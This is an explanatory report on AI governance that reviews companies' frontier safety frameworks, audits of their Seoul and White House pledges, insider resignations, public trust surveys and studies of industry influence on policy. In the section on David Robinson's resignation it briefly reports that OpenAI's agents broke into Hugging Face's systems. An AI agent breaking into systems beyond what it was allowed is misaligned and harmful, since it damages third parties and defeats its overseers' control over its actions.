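Two reports from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, differ on whether Zhipu has published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists the framework as published, while the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lists both Zhipu's and Mistral's as unpublished. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that the public can't read, but the Seoul promise was to publish one.

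### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework doesn't show that it is well written or that the company follows it. In Seoul the companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model that crossed them. METR checked which elements each of the 12 published frameworks contains. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's has none. Fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had therefore published a framework containing the core of what they promised.

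Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same documents more severely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. The median score was 18%.

These scores are very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already done. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which includes risk officers, internal audits and board committees. The best available provisions in that category would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks have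 long used such arrangements, so the newness of AI does little to justify leaving them out.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. SaferAI helped write its framework, as the paper discloses. The paper also suggests that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on the evidence available by early June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add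 their own safety controls. That objection may be fair for the overall grade, but Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

SaferAI ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts ranked it below. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their decision to grade only the text of the frameworks, while others also consider research and model documentation. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. Both groups ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest but found large gaps even at those two companies.

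### Disputed breaches and looser frameworks

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

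Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to be open about how they carry them out, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing a model card, so Google's delay was not clearly a breach. The 2023 White House commitments are more relevant because Google agreed in them to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new models within their scope, though they set no deadline either. Still, people used the model for weeks before they could read about its safety tests, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing the results.

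The case against xAI is stronger. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its own framework had promised to share evaluation results. They also report that Grok 4's cyberattack capabilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published a month later, omitted those thresholds. The draft was xAI's only basis for claiming to have met the Paris deadline, so it is hard to see how xAI could dismiss them on the grounds that a draft is not binding.

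Other changes to xAI's framework were less dramatic. In the draft, xAI said that outside experts would test its safeguards. The final text says only that xAI "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extended its coverage to manipulation and to models that act against their developers' intentions, but became vaguer elsewhere. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The new one refers to "historical rates" without a number.

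Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. METR's *Published company policies* shows four revisions since then. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, and that some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do.

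The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic published long explanations, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google. But companies also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks are too high, with no exception for cases where a competitor has already done so. A framework that makes such an exception conflicts with that promise as written.

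A serious argument for the exception is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the public may be hardly any safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the technology. But the exception also makes each company's limit depend on everyone else's. Two companies that each allow themselves slightly more risk than the other could keep raising their limits with every release without either breaking its own rules.

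Outsiders can see far less of how companies follow their frameworks day to day. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented", relying on the company's own answers to a survey. The rating was "in progress" by July 2026, when xAI had not answered the latest survey. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information on threats and dangerous capabilities as agreed, but did not say which companies had shared what. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for sharing information, but the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

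### What governments delivered

Nobody seems to have scored governments the way Wang and colleagues scored companies. But governments made few specific promises at these meetings, so the main ones can be reviewed.

| Promise | Where | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Delivered |
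| Public institutes to test models | Britain and the United States, around the Bletchley summit | Both opened, and both later changed their names | Built and renamed |
| A network of such institutes | Seoul, 2024 | First met in November 2024, took a new name in December 2025 | Built and renamed |
| Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | Seoul, 2024 | No shared thresholds in any later summit text | Left undone |
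| A US executive order and legislation | White House, 2023 | Order signed in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, with no comprehensive federal law | Dropped, and left undone |

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of a kept promise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 governments nominated experts to advise on it. It has appeared before each summit since Bletchley, giving governments a shared account of the evidence from a source other than the companies. This was one of the easier promises to keep, because the report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

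The institutes cost more and have changed more. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute has changed its name twice. Renaming an institute doesn't break a promise, and both bodies still test models. A narrower remit may even help with severe risks. The reported concerns about the American centre's independence matter more than these changes of name and remit.

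Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU joined Britain and the United States in the network. Its first meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Wang and colleagues note that members agreed at the meeting on six principles for assessing risk. Members have since run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model. The network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves out the word "safety".

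The most important failure is that governments have not published common thresholds for severe AI risk. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify the point at which frontier AI's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the French summit. The Paris statement, the New Delhi Declaration and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 set no such thresholds. The United States now has a threshold for its own review scheme, but keeps it secret. The lack of common thresholds was perhaps not a breach, because the ministers had stated an intention rather than made a firm promise. Companies also took on the job of setting thresholds in Seoul, and nine had published some by the end of 2025.

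Governments' failure to agree on risk thresholds also makes the companies harder to audit. If governments had set a threshold for help with biological weapons, for instance, a researcher could check every company's models against it. Instead, researchers have to check each company against a standard that the company wrote and can change.

A change of government can undo one side of a bargain, as happened with the American promises of 2023. When the seven companies made their promises, the White House said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Joe Biden signed the order, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The companies' promises remained in place, but the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

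More systematic checks on governments may be coming. After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI said in *Building Momentum* that it would track past and future summit promises. It would be checking some of its founding companies as well as governments.

### Whether the promises changed anything

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so a zero doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent protection against insider theft may prefer to keep quiet about it. A company can also write an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

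Audits based on published documents also favor companies that publish more. Suppose one company runs ten safety tests and describes two, and another runs three and describes them all. The second will probably score higher, although the first did more testing. An auditor with access to internal records could correct this. The White House accord of September 2026 requires each signatory to hire such an auditor, but the companies don't have to publish the findings.

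A company may have kept a promise without changing its behaviour. OpenAI earned points for paying outsiders to report flaws, but it had launched that programme in April 2023, three months before it signed the White House promises. The researchers searched back to the start of 2023, so they could find work that predated the promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind likewise already had safety frameworks when they promised in Seoul to publish them.

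To find out what a promise changed, a researcher would need to compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, using the same indicators before and after the promise. Suppose the signatories met 10 of the 30 indicators beforehand and 16 a year later, while the similar companies went from 10 to 14. The signatories would probably have gained four indicators anyway, so the promise accounts for about two of the six they gained.

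None of these audits has such a comparison group. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. The Future of Life Institute's index includes two companies that did not sign in Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Neither had published a framework, and they received an F and a D- for frameworks, the same grades as Mistral and Zhipu, which signed but did not publish one. Signing seems to have made little difference to Mistral and Zhipu, but four companies are far too few for a general conclusion, and the two that didn't sign are Chinese and work under different laws from most signatories.

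A good comparison group would be hard to find, because most leading developers have signed something and those that refuse may already care less about safety. Researchers could compare companies that sign at different times, if they measured all of them before the first one signed. They could also compare promises within the same company to see whether it acts sooner on those with a deadline.

The timing of the frameworks is the best sign so far that a promise mattered. Seventeen of the eventual Seoul signatories had no framework when the summit met. Nine had published one by the month after the deadline, and none of the other eight had joined METR's count by the end of 2025. This suggests that the deadline prompted some companies to act and that missing it had few consequences for the others. But companies may also have been preparing for regulation. California and the EU have since made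 frameworks a legal matter for many developers, so a framework published now is weak evidence about whether voluntary promises work.

Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they have done about each promise, for example after six months, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed. Such reports would be more useful if each company also described what it was already doing when it signed.

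## Interviews, insider testimony and opinion surveys

The documents companies publish reveal little about what their lobbyists tell officials or what their staff think of the safety work. Researchers have interviewed policy experts to find out more, and some employees have spoken publicly after leaving. Opinion surveys measure whether the public trusts the people who make the decisions.

### What policy experts told researchers

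The main interview study is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 interviews with experts about American AI policy in January and February 2024. They found the experts through employers, published lists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately included people with different politics and backgrounds. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with staff of European think tanks. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the study describes the companies' motives only as others see them.

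Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of the company that built it. Some also worried that regulation would favour certain goals and neglect others.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost already keeps small rivals out. Another said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect a market. That reason is now out of date, because by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public,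 according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

The experts also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up.

Most interviewees did not believe that the industry had already captured American policy, though many were concerned about how much influence it had. They would also have struggled to agree on a test for capture, because they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

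Wei and colleagues then asked which channels of influence mattered most. These are the six that experts named most often:

| Channel | Interviews | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would help China win an "arms race" |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panel discussions |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers depend on companies for computing power |
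| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

Only four interviewees named donations and gifts, and only one named information overload, in which companies send officials more material than they can assess.

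The former staffer said companies benefit from steering a debate towards technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. The staffer also described a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to testify. They gave Congress useful information based on real expertise, mixed with points that suited the company.

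The number of interviewees who named a channel does not measure how strong that channel is. Many interviewees could name agenda-setting because they had seen it have a small effect on many bills, while hardly anyone outside a politician's office would know that a single donation had stopped the most important one. The count would then rank the weaker channel first. Experts who follow the same news may also be repeating the same few stories. Two of them independently mentioned the same former French official, who had lobbied for the AI company Mistral.

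The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. But the table included donations, and few people chose them, so the experts probably did see agenda-setting as more important. The study can't show whether industry influence does more harm than good, because Wei and colleagues set aside the ways it might benefit the public.

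Later researchers have relied more on documents than on interviews. Yew and Judge studied companies' policy submissions, and Casper and colleagues studied academics' industry links. Others have counted signs of capture in news reports. This work more firmly supports some of what the experts said, particularly about agenda-setting and academia. But the interviews took place before the Seoul pledge and the White House accord, so the experts might rank the channels differently now.

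### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Former employees can describe the companies from the inside, whereas none of the experts in Wei's study was a current employee. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives".

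In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

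Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly in a personal capacity. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

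David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he said the company's culture was broken and that AI developers should operate as carefully as nuclear plants.

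OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

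That reply doesn't deal with Robinson's main point. The best defence of iterative deployment is that real users expose faults that laboratory tests miss, so a company can learn from small accidents before its models become more dangerous. This works only while the accidents stay small. Robinson cited the break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents as a sign that they may not stay small.

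### How much an insider can know

An employee may know whether a team had enough time to finish its tests, or whether colleagues privately believe what their company says in public. Robinson is an especially useful witness because outside auditors rely on the kind of report he wrote. His account suggests that a company can score well in such audits and still release its models too hastily, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's reports were false.

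Coxon's evidence is weaker on that point. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The headline on Fortune's version of the Associated Press story refers to "3 years of working at the lab", which combines his time at two companies and overstates his experience at Anthropic.

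Coxon is a better witness on whether AI companies invented their warnings of catastrophe as marketing. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say that the danger was real. His warning might also have reduced the value of the OpenAI shares he still owned. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said much the same thing. This is good evidence that some people building the technology sincerely fear it. It doesn't show that they are right about the probability, since people who work on a model have no record of past extinctions to estimate from, or why executives choose to repeat the warning to officials.

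Employees who speak out are unrepresentative of their colleagues. Someone who thinks the safety work is adequate has no reason to resign publicly over it, so public departures make a company look worse than a survey of its staff might. But current employees risk their jobs and shares if they criticise their employer. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the clause after it became public. The number of resignations is therefore a poor guide to how many employees share those concerns.

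Similar accounts from people with different jobs are more convincing than a single account. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had come second to products. Robinson described a similar problem more than two years later. None of these people was a lobbyist, so they can say much more about whether a company deserves officials' trust than about what it tells officials in private or whether it changes their decisions.

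Coxon may have influenced policy himself without attending any meetings. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. But Sanders already wanted safeguards, and companies had been disclosing accidents all summer, so Coxon's posts were at most one cause among several.

### How far the public trusts companies and governments

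Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Distrust of the companies was the same as in 2024, but opinion on the government had shifted by party. Among Democrats and those leaning Democratic, the share who doubted the government rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans and those leaning Republican it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. People seem to be judging the current administration as much as the government's ability to regulate AI. A regulator could therefore lose the confidence of many voters after an election without doing anything differently.

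Distrust looked greater when pollsters asked about the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September 2026, found that 74% of adults trusted these leaders "not so much" or not at all, while 3% trusted them a lot. The poll followed a summer of accidents and a month of public warnings, so the higher figure may reflect its timing as well as its wording.

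Politicians did little better in a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a research partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. About 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

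Many AI experts also doubt the government and AI companies. For its 2025 comparison of the public with AI experts, which includes the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, Pew surveyed about 1,000 American specialists, found largely through AI conferences. Just over half had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and about the same share doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. Experts at universities doubted the companies more than those at companies did. Employees may know their firms better or may be more inclined to excuse them, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

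### Whom people want to make the rules

Polls on who should govern AI give very different answers, mostly because they ask different questions. Gallup asked in 2025 who should create rules for companies that develop AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the research organisation RAND. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group.

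| Survey | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should create the rules? (answers could overlap) | The US government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI? (one answer) | "None of the above", followed by multinational and public-private partnerships |
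| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three would you trust most to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of them 17% |

Gallup found that most Americans want companies to write shared rules, while Navigator found that only a fifth trust companies to regulate. A lobbyist could accurately cite the first result and a critic the second, because the polls offered different choices. Gallup's respondents could support both company and government rules, but Navigator's had to choose among competing options that included independent experts.

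The RAND question is harder to interpret because it combines managing AI with operating it. Someone who wants a company to run the models and a government agency to inspect them has no obvious answer to choose. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but it could also mean distrust of every option, as it apparently did for the 17% in Navigator's poll. More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a partnership. Those who thought monitoring was especially important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

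Support for independent checks is much more consistent. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reports 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% support for letting the federal government block a dangerous system. British opinion is similar. In a survey of about 3,500 people published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

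"Independent experts" may be popular partly because the phrase doesn't refer to specific people. Actual experts have employers and funders, some of which are technology companies. People who want independent testing might not be satisfied with auditors hired by the companies, as under the White House accord, but none of these polls included a question about such auditors.

### Distrust, legitimacy and good policy

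An institution has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, even when they dislike a decision. Sargent and colleagues argue that a technically sound system of oversight may still meet resistance if the public distrusts whoever runs it. This is a practical reason to care who attends policy meetings. People may suspect even a good safety rule if it comes out of a private lunch with executives whom three-quarters of the public distrust.

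Removing the companies would not necessarily solve the problem, because people who distrust companies may distrust officials too. In Pew's survey, more people doubted the government than doubted the companies, although the two questions concerned different tasks. The popularity of partnerships in the RAND survey suggests that many people would accept companies taking part if someone else did too.

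Public preference can't settle which policies work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question is fairly demanding because it mentions a drawback, and respondents clearly objected to relying on voluntary promises. But they did not have to say which standards they wanted, and most could not judge whether a particular test would detect a model that can help make a biological weapon. Officials need technical evidence to judge that, and only the companies have some of it.

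Large majorities may also have little effect if voters care more about other things. In October 2026 Navigator found that 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. AI's share had been 7% the previous December and 11% in August. Views on the pace of AI development hardly changed. In February 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly, though Pew also reported a "not sure" answer. The summer's accidents and warnings therefore seem to have made AI a higher priority without changing many minds about its pace. That gives politicians more reason to act on views the public already held, at least while voters keep paying attention.

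## Content analyses of public comments, hearings and news reports

In content analysis, researchers count what appears in written comments, hearing transcripts and news articles. These records don't change afterwards, so others can check the count, whereas interviewees may misremember events and people who resign choose which stories to tell. At least four studies have applied the method to AI policy. One found little sign that companies overwhelm officials with information, which seems to contradict another that found signs of capture in most of the news articles it examined.

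### Citations in comments to American agencies

US federal agencies usually have to consider written public comments before they make a rule, and they often invite comments at earlier stages too. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined who gives agencies evidence through these comments, partly to test for information capture.

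Tran and colleagues found 40 consultations on AI, run by 10 agencies, that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with near-identical letters from organised campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. An AI model then extracted the citations, and the researchers classified each source as a research article, legal source, government document or website. In comments the researchers had marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the format.

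Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers compared the groups at equal length. The last column of this table applies each ratio to their estimate for a business comment of average length.

| Who wrote the comment | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations at average length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
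| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade groups cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, but the two did not clearly differ in how often they cited research. The researchers suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal arguments to their trade groups.

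Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many references in their comments as companies did. This counts against information capture through comments alone, in which companies would gain influence by citing more references than anyone else could match.

The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found this pattern in industry comments. About half of the business comments cited the business's own work, but businesses did not reliably differ from other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The business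 figure is based on only 117 citations, so it is tentative and needs further research.

### Influence that citation counts would miss

Comparing comments at equal length leaves out the amount of material, which would matter to an overloaded official. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore contain roughly the same number of citations, but the official would have twice as much to read. Businesses also sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

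Citations also help officials check claims, but the claims that matter most in information capture are the ones officials can't check. Suppose a company writes that a proposed safety test would delay every launch by six weeks. Only the company knows whether this is true, and it has no public source to cite. A comment full of such claims would have few citations but could still mislead an agency that lacks its own experts. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations, so they can't distinguish such a comment from one with little substance.

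The comments also don't record private contact. Someone who can phone a senior official has less need to put their best arguments in a public file. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. The 2026 consultations between the National Security Agency and AI companies would not appear in data drawn from public comments.

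The study also doesn't show whether comments changed any rules. Many of the consultations have not led to regulation, so there is often no final rule to examine. Research on other subjects, which Tran and colleagues review, has produced mixed results. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments. Later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, did have disproportionate influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so even a comment that an agency discusses at length may have had no influence. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love explains as a way of preparing for lawsuits.

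The sample is limited in what it shows about frontier AI companies because "business" covers every kind of firm that commented, so OpenAI is counted the same way as a small software supplier. The number of consultations is also uncertain, because one of the statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 consultations.

Removing short comments also removed most comments from the general public. Individuals wrote about 80% of the comments that the researchers discarded for length. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted every comment in a 2024 American consultation on open-weight models. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments, and firms sent 30. The public dominated this consultation by number of senders, although a count of citations might favour organisations.

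Aaronson and Moreno also studied consultations in Australia and Colombia. Firms sent about a quarter of the published Australian submissions, and academics sent more than half of the 73 Colombian ones. In all three countries officials seemed unresponsive to the comments, though they may have used them without saying so. If officials generally pay little attention to comments, commenting is a poor way for companies or anyone else to capture policy.

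### The Senate's Oversight of AI hearings

Senate committees choose who testifies at their hearings, whereas anyone can submit a public comment. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) analysed the six Oversight of AI hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the paper's own list of witnesses gives this only partial support.

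| Leach's category | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Research and technology industry | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Media companies and trade groups | 3 | The chief executive of the publisher Condé Nast |
| Academia | 3 | Stuart Russell |
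| Other | 2 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

The industry had at most 11 of the 21 witnesses, and that count includes Bengio, who runs no AI company and is better known as a university scientist. Elsewhere the paper counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which doesn't match the list. Three of the eight pure industry witnesses came from small firms that make synthetic voices or detect fake recordings, and their interests differ from OpenAI's. The industry was still the largest single group, and nobody testified for a trade union.

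Leach read the transcripts for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared and found three, one of which was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed the same two goals among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. Leach sees a pattern in which companies make hedged predictions and senators repeat them as facts.

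Another shared assumption was that nobody can stop AI's development. William Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used almost the same words. Leach calls the third assumption AI nationalism, the belief that American AI companies advance American values and that strict rules would threaten the country's lead or resemble China's rules. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned senators against copying the "Chinese model". Senator Chris Coons wanted to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

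Assumptions like these can take an option off the agenda before anyone has examined it. Bengio and Russell, who testified at the second hearing, had signed an open letter that year asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Blumenthal mentioned the idea at that hearing and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." A senator who believes a pause is impossible has no reason to ask what its drawbacks would be, how the government could enforce it, or whether a shorter or narrower one might work.

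It is much less clear that the companies gave senators these beliefs. Senator Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Nvidia's Dally did at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits came from Russell, an academic who has long argued for strict safety rules. He put the cash value of general-purpose AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Many Americans interested in technology probably shared these ideas before the hearings began, and officials have their own reasons to worry about China.

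The assumptions, including that AI is inevitable, did not rule out fairly strict proposals to control who may build it. Altman suggested at the first hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Congress did not adopt their proposal.

Leach was the only person to code the transcripts, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same three assumptions. The paper doesn't count how often each one came up or was challenged. It quotes no witness from the two hearings where a reader would most expect to find dissent, the one on journalism and the last one, where former insiders testified.

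Leach also takes a side in the title by calling the assumptions "misunderstandings". Leach argues that AI models copy existing work rather than learn, and that the promised benefits are speculative. AI has become far more capable since these hearings, so some of the predictions now look more reasonable. But Leach's concern about who benefits and who is harmed doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

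### What organisations told the European Commission

In February 2020, about a year before it proposed the EU's AI Act, the European Commission published a policy paper with an online questionnaire asking which rules respondents wanted. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 of the 1,216 replies, each from an organisation with a location in the EU. It excludes replies from private citizens and organisations based elsewhere, as well as 460 that didn't identify the sender. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of the 505.

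Respondents rated the importance of six mandatory requirements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and rules on liability and safety. In another six questions, respondents said how concerned they were about possible harms, such as discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights.

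| Group | Importance of mandatory requirements | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Academic institutions | 4.54 | 4.39 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.76 | 4.57 |

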